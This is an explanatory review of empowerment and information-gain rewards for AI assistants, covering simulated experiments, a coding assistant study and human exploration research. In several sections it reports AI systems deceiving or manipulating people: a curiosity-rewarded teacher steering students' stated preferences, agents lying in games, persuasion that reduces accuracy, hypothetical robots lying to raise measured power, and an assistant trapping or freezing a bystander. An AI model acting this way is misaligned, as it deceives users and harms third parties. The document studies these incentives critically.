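*AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* (Du et al., 2020) simulated a person on a grid, hemmed in by blocks too heavy for them to move. A robot could move the blocks but didn't know where the person wanted to go. It simulated 1,000 random futures and estimated the person's empowerment as the logarithm of the number of different outcomes. For comparison, another robot tried to infer the goal from the person's movements.

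In one test, four blocks surrounded the person. When the rival robot considered only two possible goals and one was correct, the person always reached the goal, in 2.6 steps on average. The success rate fell to 50% when the rival considered every square a possible goal, and to 55% when it considered two goals and both were wrong. In the failed runs, the rival put a block on top of the goal, and the person then waited beside it, which gave the rival no further clues. With the empowerment robot, the person always reached the goal but took 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.6 when one of the rival's two goals was correct.

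Du and colleagues then asked 20 people to play Lunar Lander with a copilot that could override their commands but couldn't see the landing site. The copilot had to learn while people played, so the researchers used a faster estimate of the player's influence, the variance of the lander's final position over ten random simulated flights. They added this as a small bonus to a reward for landing successfully. People landed 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% with one trained without the bonus. The bonus made the lander slower and steadier. Participants also rated their control higher with the bonus (4.7 out of 7 versus 3.6), but this difference wasn't significant after correcting for the number of questions.

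Variance is a crude estimate of control because it includes random movement. For example, a trapdoor that drops someone on a random cell would score well. When the bonus was too large, the copilot overrode the player and kept the lander hovering, so it never landed. The experiment shows that some extra controllability helps people land, as long as a reward for landing balances it.

### Learning which actions matter

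Random simulations become less informative as the number of possible futures grows. The algorithm in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* instead uses records of what happened to estimate effective empowerment, which is the person's influence given how they actually behave.

It does this with a matching game. The researchers take a batch of moments from the records, each paired with a state that occurred some time later, and mix up the pairs. One network, φ, sees the state s, the assistant's action a_R and the person's action a_H, and has to pick out the later state s⁺ that really followed. Another network, φ′, plays the same game without seeing the person's action. A third, ψ, turns each later state into a list of numbers that the other two can compare with their own. Researchers call this contrastive learning. After enough training, and up to a constant, the networks satisfy

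φ(s, a_R, a_H) · ψ(s⁺) = log [ P(s⁺ | s, a_R, a_H) / P(s⁺) ]

φ′(s, a_R) · ψ(s⁺) = log [ P(s⁺ | s, a_R) / P(s⁺) ]

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels P(s⁺) and leaves the log ratio that serves as the assistant's reward.

Suppose Ana is equally likely to want any of four rooms, and her assistant has opened all the doors. If she walks towards the kitchen, the probability that she will soon be there might rise from 0.25 to 0.9. When she arrives, the assistant gets a reward of log₂(0.9/0.25), or 1.85 bits. If the doors are locked, her step doesn't change where she will end up, and the assistant gets no reward. The assistant doesn't need a list of rooms or a model of how doors work.

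The researchers tested the new method on harder versions of Du and colleagues' grid. With two blocks, it took longer to learn than the old method but eventually did about as well. With more blocks, up to ten, it did much better than the old method, which did worse than an assistant that acted at random.

Another test of the method used Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The assistant's only input was images of the kitchen, and a program trained by imitation played the person's part. The scores are the rewards the pair earned from cooking. The empowerment assistant was not given these rewards during training.

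| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the cook's reward | Du and colleagues' estimate | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
| Cramped room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

The random assistant was a surprisingly strong baseline. In the cramped room, it scored far higher than the assistant that tried to infer the cook's reward, so a mistaken attempt to help can be worse than no attempt. Effective empowerment beat the random assistant by 21% to 40%.

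In one episode in the ring-shaped kitchen, the assistant waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one too, although another pot was nearly full. This made the cook's choice of pot matter more. A cook who just wanted soup quickly might have preferred help with the nearly full pot.

These scores are good evidence that influence and success go together in a kitchen where nearly everything the cook can affect is an ingredient, a dish or a pot. The kitchen had nothing like the board of useless switches that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues used to separate influence from success.

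The experiments also involved no real people, as the researchers acknowledge. They note that the assistant must be able to observe the person's actions, which may be hard outside a game. An assistant that could limit its own observations might also raise its score without helping anyone. The researchers warn that the reward conflicts with goals that narrow a person's options, such as having a child, and that someone could reverse its sign to train an assistant that weakens a political opponent.

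### A coding assistant that stops early

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to autocomplete for programmers. They describe a common annoyance in which a programmer accepts a large block of suggested code, then has to find and fix the one wrong assumption in it. They wanted an assistant that writes the obvious parts and stops when there is a decision to make.

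Their method, Empower, starts with a finished program and cuts it at a random point. A language model reads the code before the cut and estimates how probable the code after it is, one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word). The method keeps the longest continuation whose total surprise stays below a limit η:

i* = the largest i for which −log₂ π̂(next i tokens | code so far) < η

The researchers then train the assistant to write exactly those tokens and stop. Suppose η is 0.32, so the model must give the whole continuation a probability above 80%. If the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.98 and 0.30, the first three have a combined probability of 0.84, and adding the fourth lowers it to 0.25. The assistant learns to write three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

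The model that estimates these probabilities isn't given the problem the program is supposed to solve, so it predicts code that any program would need better than code that depends on the problem. This difference provides an easy way to find many of the decisions that a programmer would want to make.

### How much of this is empowerment?

Ellis and colleagues justify the rule with a short derivation from effective empowerment. They consider only the influence of the person's next action, and drop the part of the objective that covers their influence later on. If x is what the person types next and x⁺ is the later text, then, given the code so far,

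I(x; x⁺) = H(x) − H(x | x⁺) ≤ H(x)

So the entropy of the next piece of text is an upper limit on its influence. The researchers estimate this entropy from a single example, using how surprising the programmer's actual text was. Predictable text has little influence by this measure, so the assistant can write it without taking much influence away from the person.

In the formal model, this limit is exact. The person can add to the program but not delete anything, so the later text always shows what they typed, and H(x | x⁺) is zero. Influence is then the same as unpredictability. An unusual variable name counts as much as an unusual algorithm if both are equally surprising, and someone typing random digits exerts 3.3 bits of influence with each digit.

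A predictable choice can also be important. If nine in ten programmers sort a certain list in ascending order, the assistant may learn to fill in that order, even though the choice of order could be the only one that matters to the tenth programmer.

The training doesn't measure whether people have more influence afterwards. The assistant learns by imitating selected text, and Google's language model Gemma wrote the programs it learned from. The method is therefore an empowerment-inspired rule for deciding when to stop, and its success is only weak evidence about the full objective.

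### Simulated programmers and real ones

In the main experiments, a large language model played the programmer. It could accept or reject each suggestion and then write up to ten tokens of its own. Ellis and colleagues used 554 competitive programming problems and compared Empower with untrained assistants and with assistants trained to write continuations of fixed or random length. The table shows the share of problems for which the final program passed every test.

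| Assistant | Simulated programmer | Empower | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-27B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | Gemma-3-27B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.3-70B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

Empower did best in every row, although its lead in the fifth is within the margin of error. Shorter suggestions alone don't explain the result. When Llama-3.3-70B simulated the programmer, it accepted suggestions more often from untrained assistants limited to ten tokens than from Empower, but solved fewer problems with them. The comparison doesn't include a programmer working alone, so it doesn't show whether the programmer did better with an assistant than without one.

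Eighteen people then tried two assistants, Empower and an untrained model limited to 20 tokens, without knowing which was which. Each person spent 25 minutes on a Python problem alone and 15 minutes on the same problem with each assistant.

| | Empower | Untrained, up to 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Would enjoy using more | 78% | 22% |
| Found its suggestions more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
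| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The difference in enjoyment was statistically significant (p = 0.015), but the difference in relevance wasn't (p = 0.240). People rejected or ignored more than 90% of the suggestions from both assistants. They accepted fewer suggestions from Empower, about 17 each compared with 21, because it made far fewer. In a summary of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* for general readers, the researchers suggest that people like an assistant that does the easy work and leaves them the interesting part. People may also just like being interrupted less. The study can't separate these explanations, because participants didn't try an assistant trained to make equally short suggestions without regard to predictability.

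The assistant that people used also had a higher limit than the one in the simulations, four bits instead of 0.32, so it learned from continuations with a total probability of only about 6% under the model. If each token has a probability of 0.95, the lower limit allows four tokens and the higher one allows 54. The higher limit also allows three choices with a probability of 50% each, so it is hard to say that the assistant completed only obvious text. Ellis and colleagues chose this limit after a pilot study in which people tended to prefer it, so human feedback helped decide how much the assistant should write, even though the training itself needs none.

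The study doesn't report whether people solved the problems faster or more often with Empower. Its strongest result is about preference, and people can prefer help that weakens them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of real conversations with AI assistants, found that users gave higher approval ratings to interactions with more potential to disempower them. The share of the work a person does isn't a reliable measure of empowerment either. The LessWrong post *a few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that people who have AI write all their code aren't necessarily disempowered in an important sense, and that many would welcome the help.

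Fifteen minutes is also too short to show what people can do later without the assistant. A student might learn more from writing the predictable code than from having the assistant fill it in. In *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026), language models helping simulated students stepped in earlier and more often than human helpers did, and often gave away much of the solution. The paper mentions Ellis and colleagues' approach as a possible remedy, but describes the balance between short-term help and long-term success as an open problem.

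### The person in the way

All of these assistants had one person to help. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025, revised 2026) adds a bystander. In its set of simulated grids, Disempower-Grid, the assistant is supposed to help only the user. The user and the bystander are each trying to reach their own goals, and one person's success doesn't reduce the other's reward. Depending on the grid, the assistant either walks around and moves the boxes next to it or moves any box from a distance.

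To estimate the user's empowerment, the assistant considers each step the user could take next and simulates many futures in which everybody then moves at random. The estimate is the mutual information between that step and the square where the user ends up. The people in the experiment, who are also simulated, take the shortest path to their goals instead of moving at random, so the assistant may keep moves available that nobody would make.

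Yang and colleagues say that an assistant disempowers the bystander if the bystander has less empowerment over time than they would with a reference assistant that acts at random:

D = J(random assistant) − J(trained assistant) > 0

Here J is the bystander's expected empowerment, summed over an episode with a discount for later steps. The comparison includes harm by omission. For example, the bystander is worse off if a random assistant would sometimes have moved a box out of their way and the trained one never does.

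In one grid, the assistant learned to push a box into a narrow hallway, which freed the user and shut the bystander in. It could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside, and it could have pulled the box back afterwards, but it did neither. In another grid, the assistant could freeze the bystander for four steps. It learned to do this more and more often, though its reward depended only on the user's empowerment.

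The researchers also proved a condition under which this has to happen. They call an action a local tradeoff if it raises the user's future empowerment and lowers the bystander's by at least δ. Let η measure how much more often the trained assistant chooses such actions than the random one, and let ε be the most that the bystander could gain from everything else the trained assistant does differently. Then

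D ≥ ηδ − ε

If the assistant blocks Ana's neighbour three more times than a random assistant would, he loses 0.5 bits each time, and its other behaviour gives him at most one bit, then he loses at least 0.5 bits overall. The proof is simple arithmetic, but it shows the need to look for actions that help Ana slightly and harm her neighbour much more. An assistant that counts only Ana's empowerment has a reason to take an action that gives her 0.01 bits and takes three bits from her neighbour. Hallways and doors that the assistant can block create many such opportunities.

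Across the conditions Yang and colleagues tested, assistants that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 27% to 56% of cases. Assistants that instead tried to get the user to their goal disempowered the bystander in 49% to 96%. The bystander therefore fared worse when the assistant pursued the user's actual goal, which suggests that the disempowerment comes mainly from serving only one person rather than from measuring help in bits.

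An obvious remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this on 110 versions of a grid with a hallway, which differed only in the positions of the goals and their keys. The original assistant had disempowered the bystander in 106 of these. The new one raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. Across all 106, the bystander earned more reward than with the original assistant, and the user earned less. In an example the researchers describe in detail, both people were still better off than with a random assistant.

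Whether the user's loss is acceptable depends on whose interests the assistant should serve, a question Yang and colleagues leave open. But adding up bits already answers it in one way, because the assistant may still take a bit from Ana's neighbour whenever that gives Ana more than one. Heitzig and Potham's proposal gives extra weight to whoever has the least power, so it would sometimes forbid the same trade.

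## Do these objectives reward manipulation?

The assistants that disempowered bystanders did so by moving boxes or freezing people in place. An assistant that can talk could get similar results by changing what people believe or want, and a reward measured in bits may give it an incentive to do so.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) analyses manipulation in terms of incentive, intent, covertness and harm, and in the strictest sense manipulation requires all four. A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so raises its reward during training. It has intent if it acts on that incentive reliably, as though it had planned the effect, and not just by accident while exploring. Carroll and colleagues stress that intent in this sense implies nothing about whether the system has a mind. The influence is covert if the person doesn't know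 how the system is trying to change them, and harmful if they would have been better off without it.

Manipulation is covert, unlike persuasion and coercion. Someone who knows about the influence has been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. Manipulation doesn't require lying. For example, if I don't want you to board a plane, I can tell you about real crashes that happened recently.

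A system can have an incentive to influence people without manipulating them. A program that chooses maths exercises has an incentive to change what students believe, and it would be useless without one. Other systems have a harmful incentive but lack the data or ability to act on it. A reward formula can therefore show only whether the incentive exists, and it takes experiments to find out whether the system manipulates people.

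### Rewards for influencing others

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded agents directly for influencing one another. Each agent compares what another agent is likely to do with what it would probably have done if the first agent had acted differently:

c = D_KL( p(aⱼ | aₖ, s) ‖ p(aⱼ | s) )

Here aₖ is the influencer's action, aⱼ is the other agent's action, and p(aⱼ | s) averages over all the actions the influencer could have taken. On average, c equals the mutual information between the two actions. The researchers added c to the reward from the game.

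Suppose an agent points left or right equally often, and a visitor always goes where it points. The agent earns one bit each time, whether the exit it points to is open or locked, so the formula itself gives the agent an incentive to be obeyed. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that the reward does not depend on whether the influence benefits the agent or its targets.

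In simulation, however, the agents cooperated. Jaques and colleagues used two games in which agents collect apples and everyone does better if they coordinate. In Cleanup, somebody has to clean a river, and in Harvest, the agents can exhaust a shared supply. Groups with influence rewards collected more apples than ordinary agents in both games, and in Harvest the ordinary agents barely learned. One influencer in Cleanup moved only when going for an apple, so its movements signaled apples that other agents couldn't see.

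The researchers then let the agents send each other symbols with no preset meaning. In Cleanup, training the choice of symbols worked best when it rewarded only influence, not apples. Across 100 training setups for both games, agents that were influenced more often tended to collect more apples, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest.

Jaques and colleagues explain that the messages were helpful because the listeners were rewarded only for apples, so they could ignore any message that didn't help them get more. The listeners also met the same speakers repeatedly, so a speaker that sent unreliable messages would have lost its influence. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold in one-off encounters. For example, a visitor who asks an agent for the exit once and is sent to a locked door has no chance to learn to ignore it. Jaques and colleagues also acknowledge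 that actions, unlike messages, can influence others without their cooperation, as when an agent blocks a doorway.

Experiments with large language models fit the explanation about repeated encounters. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), agents playing a game about sustainability announced their intentions and sometimes lied. Deception became less effective when the other agents could take an agent's past actions into account. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) found that leading models can persuade, deceive and coerce one another. These results show what language models can do, but not what an influence reward would teach them. There is no direct evidence that such a reward leads a system to manipulate people.

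### Rewards for learning about the user

An assistant that is curious about its user could ask intrusive questions or make the user easier to predict. Carroll and colleagues describe the incentive to make users predictable in recommender systems, where predictable users may be easier to keep engaged. Researchers have derived this incentive from causal diagrams by checking whether any path from the system's actions to its reward runs through the user's preferences. Showing that deployed systems act on the incentive is harder. The spread of angry posts and clickbait is consistent with manipulation, but could also have other causes, such as how social networks work.

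Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, trained a language model to teach simulated students who preferred either stories or hands-on activities. After each exchange, a second model used the conversation to estimate the probability of each preference. The teacher model received a reward for good teaching and a curiosity reward based on this estimate.

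The researchers compared several versions of the curiosity reward. One was the increase in the probability of the student's true preference. Another was information gain, which measures how far the estimate moved in either direction. A third, based on entropy, increased with the certainty of the estimate, even when the estimate was wrong. The table shows how often an AI judge rated each teacher as adapting better to the student than a teacher trained without the curiosity reward.

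| Curiosity reward | Students who prefer stories | Students who prefer hands-on activities |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in probability of the true preference | 94% | 56.5% |
| Information gain | 66.5% | 81.5% |
| Certainty, right or wrong | 0.5% | 96% |

The teacher rewarded for certainty treated nearly everyone as a hands-on learner. In one conversation, a student said they loved stories and games. The teacher replied that it preferred hands-on learning too and suggested experiments, and the student then said they learned best by doing. Wan and colleagues call this "controlling behavior". They attribute it partly to the teaching reward, which did not depend on what each student preferred.

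If a controlling teacher gets the same answer from both kinds of student, an ideal observer would learn nothing from it about which kind a student is. But the model that estimated the preferences apparently treated such answers as evidence of what the student preferred. Ratings of overall quality didn't reveal the problem. A judge that wasn't told to consider the student's preference favoured the controlling teacher over the one without curiosity in 65% of comparisons.

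Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing an information reward producing manipulation, but the students were language models. Rewarding the true preference largely fixed the problem, but it required knowing that preference during training. The researchers knew it because they had assigned it themselves, while real users' preferences aren't labeled.

Wan and colleagues didn't test whether curiosity makes questions more intrusive, and they leave privacy to future work. Their second scenario shows how curiosity could have that effect. A fitness adviser talks to simulated users with 20 attributes, including religion and political views, but only five affect the best exercise plan. The adviser's target was the plan, so asking about religion wouldn't help. If the target were the whole profile, a question about religion could be rewarded as much as one about injuries. Even relevant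 questions can be personal. For example, the researchers' scripted adviser asks some users whether they are comfortable with their finances.

The reward can also affect how many questions an agent asks. A teacher rewarded at every turn for accurately estimating a student's preference learned to prolong conversations. Rewarding only improvements in the estimate removed this incentive, because further conversation earned nothing once the teacher knew the preference.

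Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* that a system trained to ask questions could collect unnecessary personal information. Their reward counts only details needed for the final answer. The trained model asked questions in response to roughly 90% of vague requests but only 5% of complete ones. But their simulated users always cooperated, so the experiment can't show how the model would treat someone who would rather not answer.

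### Belief change without truth

Suppose an assistant earns the information gain in its user's beliefs instead of its own. It makes a claim that Ana considers as likely to be true as false, and afterwards she is 90% sure of it. The divergence between her old and new beliefs is

0.9 · log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 bits

The assistant earns 0.53 bits whether the claim is true or false. A measure of accuracy would distinguish the two cases. One option is the change in the logarithm of the probability that Ana gives to the truth:

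| | Claim is true | Claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the belief change | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Change in accuracy | +0.85 bits | −2.32 bits |

If 90% of such claims are true, Ana's accuracy also improves by 0.53 bits on average. The size of a belief change is therefore a fair measure of what someone has learned, as long as their confidence is justified. If only half of the claims are true, Ana loses 0.74 bits of accuracy on average, while the assistant still earns 0.53 bits per claim. About 73% of the claims would have to be true for her to be no worse off on average.

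The closest evidence from real people comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Nearly 77,000 UK adults took part, and those in the treatment groups talked to language models that tried to change their opinions on political issues. In one condition, the persuading model generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and another model chose the one it predicted would change the person's opinion most. This raised a small model's effect from about six percentage points to nine.

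Telling models to provide facts and evidence also worked well, changing opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling them to be persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. After a month, 36% to 42% of one model's effect on opinions remained.

The models in this experiment had to move people towards a chosen position, and were not given an information reward. Political opinions also aren't simply true or false, as weather forecasts are. The study measured persuasion, but not whether the influence was covert or harmful. It still shows that choosing replies for their effect on beliefs can persuade real people, and that accuracy can fall when persuasion improves.

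*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) warns that a reward for persuasion could encourage manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) uses belief change to measure how strongly an AI system has manipulated someone. It cites an experiment in which conversational agents with hidden objectives steered users towards harmful financial and emotional decisions, although nobody had told the agents which tactics to use. Researchers gave the agents those objectives, so the manipulation didn't arise from a reward for information.

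### When false beliefs help people reach their goals

Rewarding an agent for people's success instead of their beliefs doesn't always favour honesty. Heitzig and Potham think a robot maximising their measure of human power might mislead people about one another. This could happen when everyone would get worse results if people predicted each other correctly.

Suppose snow blocks a path that Ana shares with her neighbour, and either of them can clear it alone. Each knows that the other often clears it, so each goes out on only 60% of snowy mornings, and the path stays blocked on 16% of those mornings. A robot could falsely tell each of them that the other is away. If both then go out every time, the path always gets cleared.

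Each person's chance of getting out rises from 84% to 100%. If this is the only goal on the robot's list, each person's power rises from −0.5 bits to zero. The measure doesn't count the second person's wasted work, or how meeting outside with their shovels affects their trust in the robot.

In an earlier version of the theory, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), the robot has one model of what each person expects others to do and another of what the others will actually do. It uses the first to predict each person's choices and the second to calculate whether those choices succeed. If false expectations lead to better results, the robot has an incentive to create them. A robot that maximises channel capacity without modelling beliefs has no incentive to create false beliefs or to correct them.

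Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for the divergence between what people expect of others and what the others will do. Suppose the robot's lie leaves Ana only 10% sure that her neighbour will clear the path, when in fact he always will. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of her expectation from his behaviour is 3.3 bits, much more than the half bit of power she gains. If the penalty and her power have equal weight, the lie now lowers the robot's score. The penalty would also encourage the robot to share its predictions, but if those were wrong, people would adopt its mistakes.

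The two researchers aren't sure that this kind of deception is always undesirable, because the robot would use it only to increase people's total power. They present the case as a hypothesis and don't analyze it formally. In the 2025 paper's simulation, a robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and get out of a person's way. The simulation included only one person, so the robot couldn't lie to them about anyone else.

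### Testing the remedies on a deceived user

Researchers could try to prevent manipulation by rewarding the user's influence instead of the agent's, by measuring success against the user's actual goal, or by penalising false beliefs. A hard test for all three is a user who has been deceived but whose actions still have large effects.

Suppose Ana is choosing which of four charities will receive a donation: one each for housing, medicine, education and food. She is equally likely to favour any of these causes. Her assistant describes the charities, either accurately or with the descriptions shuffled so that none is right. In both cases, she is 97% sure of each description and gives each of the other three causes a probability of 1%.

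| | Accurate descriptions | Shuffled descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's empowerment | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Her effective empowerment | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Goal revelation | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Chance of funding the cause she wants | 100% | 0% |
| Her surprise on learning what a charity really does | 0.04 bits | 6.64 bits |

These are only calculations. Direct evidence on how well the remedies work with people whom an assistant could deceive is missing.

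Rewarding Ana's influence removes the incentive to make her obedient. If she always followed the assistant's advice, her choice would be predictable from that advice, and her effective empowerment would be zero. But the assistant gets the same reward for shuffling the descriptions as for giving them correctly.

The assistant may even get more reward by lying. Suppose three of the charities are frauds. If Ana knows this, she will choose the fourth whatever cause she prefers, so her effective empowerment will be zero. If the assistant hides the fraud, she will choose by cause and her effective empowerment will be two bits, even though she will usually choose a fraudulent charity.

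Measuring Ana's actual success at her goal works better. Measuring goal revelation doesn't help, as the swapped drinks machine showed. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues don't claim that any measure of actual success is a safe objective by itself. In the snow example, a robot could raise everyone's success by lying. Ana's own feedback would also be unreliable, because she thinks she has funded the right cause.

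Their framework also assumes that a person's goal is fixed before the interaction begins, so it can't represent an assistant that talks Ana into preferring a cause that is easier to fund. Holding the assistant to her original goal would remove its incentive to change that goal, but people also change their goals for good reasons, such as learning that a charity doesn't work. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people in advance how they would like to be influenced, and afterwards whether they approve of the change, though someone who has been deceived might still approve.

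A penalty for false beliefs would apply to the shuffled descriptions. It would also apply to true but misleading statements, like the stories about plane crashes, if they left someone with a false idea of the risk. But the assistant would have to know both the truth and what Ana believes. Heitzig and Potham's version covers only beliefs about how other people will behave, so it wouldn't cover the charities. Extending it to everything Ana might believe would bring back the problem of trivia, because telling her the digits on the hallway screen would reduce the penalty by 20 bits, about three times as much as correcting her belief about a charity.

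## What people treat as useful information

People also look for information that no task requires, and psychologists have tested whether the formulas used for artificial agents predict what people look for. A formula could predict these choices without measuring usefulness, because what attracts people is not always what they consider useful. For example, someone may spend an evening on crossword clues they wouldn't call useful, and leave a letter from the tax office unopened although reading it would save them money. Researchers have recorded people's choices and also asked them to rate how useful they consider the information.

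### Elements that lead to more elements

*Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) analysed how 29,493 people played Little Alchemy 2, an online game that gives no rewards. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine two elements at a time. Water and fire make steam, for example, and clay and life make a human. There are 720 elements to find, but only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations produce anything. On average, people tried 158 combinations and found 51 elements.

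The researchers defined an element's empowerment as the number of different elements it can lead to. A human leads to 83 and an alien to one. As in the grid examples, the logarithm of this count gives empowerment in bits, which is 6.4 for the human and zero for the alien. The main rival explanation was uncertainty, which is higher for elements the player has rarely used. An element's uncertainty is √(log T / (t + 1)), where T is the number of combinations tried so far and t is how often the player has used that element.

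Brändle and colleagues paired each combination a player chose with a random one the player could have chosen, and tested how well each measure predicted the choice. Empowerment had a weight of 0.38 and uncertainty had a weight of 0.22. People also tended to reuse whatever they had just used, partly because failed elements stay on the screen, but empowerment's weight stayed about the same after accounting for this.

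Players may simply want combinations that work, and a combination that fails can't be empowering. When the researchers compared successful choices only with successful alternatives, and failures only with failures, empowerment still predicted choices, but its weight was only 0.08. Much of the original effect may therefore come from players' wish to succeed. Success doesn't explain when people stopped playing, though, because they were more likely to continue after creating empowering elements but less likely to continue after successes in general.

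Players don't know the rules in advance, so they have to use the meaning of an element's name to guess what it could lead to. To test this, the researchers paid people ten cents per new element to play one of two smaller versions of the game. In one version, 97 people saw ordinary names and pictures. In the other, 98 people played by the same rules with scrambled pictures and invented names such as "Vode" and "Froint". With ordinary names, the weights were 0.30 for empowerment and 0.09 for uncertainty. With invented names, the weight for uncertainty was still 0.09, but people no longer favoured empowering elements. People therefore had to understand the names to pursue empowerment, even though names aren't part of its formula.

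### Learning progress and an unlearnable game

In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (2021), Ten, Kaushik and colleagues asked 382 people to divide 250 turns among four guessing games. Each game had its own family of cartoon monsters, and the player guessed which of two foods a monster liked. In the easiest game, one feature, such as the size of a flame, determined the answer. The second game added an irrelevant feature, the third required combining two features, and in the fourth the answer was random. The researchers told 196 of the participants to learn as much as they could about all four families and to expect a test. The other 186 could play whatever they liked.

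| Game | Share of turns, free to choose | Share of turns, told to learn |
|---|---|---|
| One feature matters | 33% | 21% |
| One feature matters, one doesn't | 21% | 19% |
| Two features combine | 22% | 23% |
| Random | 23% | 37% |

People who were trying to learn spent the most time on the game that had nothing to learn. This suggests that people, like AI agents, can get stuck on a "noisy TV", a source of random input that teaches them nothing.

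The researchers then modelled each person's choices with a score for each game:

U = w₁ · (share of correct guesses) + w₂ · (learning progress)

Both quantities are calculated from the last 15 guesses in that game, and learning progress is the change in the share of correct guesses between the earlier and later parts of those 15. The model with both terms fitted better than a model with either term alone for 74% of the people who were free to choose and 71% of those told to learn. It averaged 492 on a standard measure of fit that penalises extra terms, compared with 693 for random choice, and lower scores are better.

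This fit shows that learning progress affects people's choices, but not that everyone seeks it. The average weight on progress was close to zero in both groups (0.08 and 0.06), with a standard deviation of about 0.64, so many people seem to have avoided games in which their results were changing. Among people whose choices depended mainly on progress, 64% mastered all three learnable games, compared with 35% of people who mainly chose the games they got wrong most often.

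Learning progress may also matter more when people decide whether to stay somewhere than when they choose where to go. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and Mars found that people were more likely to stay in an environment while they were learning quickly there, but both novelty and expected progress influenced where they went next. Researchers also disagree on the formula for progress. In *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) argue for a version that counts losses as well as gains, as OMNI's did, and call for experiments that could tell the versions apart.

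### Adults, children and agents in the same game

In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) compared people directly with artificial agents. They gave 24 adults and 26 children aged eight or older up to 20 minutes in Crafter, the Minecraft-like game, without mentioning any goal or score. They calculated three quantities from each player's record. Entropy measured how varied the player's situations were. Information gain measured how new each combination of situation and action was, based on a count of how often the player had tried it. Empowerment was the one-step channel capacity in each situation, estimated from the player's experience and added up over all situations.

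Players with higher entropy and empowerment unlocked more of the game's achievements, such as making tools. Information gain was not consistently related to achievements. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that a player can gain a lot of information by trying every button in front of every object, even though they mostly learn that nothing happens. Children gained as much information as adults but did worse on most measures of exploration.

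Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising, so the researchers suggest rewarding agents for variety early and for control later. But these results don't show that either quantity motivated the players. A player's situation included the objects they were carrying, so collecting something new created new situations, which could raise both measures. Players who unlocked many achievements would therefore tend to score well, whatever their goals were. The researchers acknowledge that their sample is small and that the results depend on how they defined a situation.

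The agents trained on intrinsic rewards explored less well than the adults, and agents in general needed more than 100 times as many steps as people to reach similar performance. An agent rewarded for achievements unlocked about as many per game, on average, as adults did. Goals, which none of the three formulas includes, may also have helped the children. Among the ten children who talked to themselves enough for the researchers to analyse, those who voiced more goals, such as "I need meat!", unlocked more achievements (a correlation of 0.8), but ten children are too few for this to be more than a hint.

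Moreno-Bote and colleagues argue that a single intrinsic objective must lie behind all of an animal's drives and goals. Otherwise we would need a further goal to explain how the animal chooses among them, and another to explain that one. The experiments instead found mixtures of empowerment and uncertainty in one game, and of progress and the share of correct guesses in another. One underlying objective could produce such mixtures, but these experiments can't show whether it does.

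### Wanting to know and preferring not to

Games leave out many reasons for wanting information. In *How People Decide What They Want to Know*, Sharot and Sunstein (2020) propose that people consider how information would affect their actions, their feelings and their thinking. Each effect can be good or bad, and people combine them into an overall value:

V = β₁ · (use in action) + β₂ · (effect on feelings) + β₃ · (effect on thinking)

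People avoid information when its value to them is negative. Howard's value of information counts only how much the information improves decisions, and it is never negative. By his measure, a perfect forecast was worth 1.4 to Ana. But suppose a forecast of rain spoils her morning, a loss of 5 on the same scale, while a forecast of dry weather doesn't affect her mood. It rains on 30% of days, so her average loss from reading the forecast is 1.5. That is slightly more than the 1.4 she gains from better decisions, so she is better off not looking.

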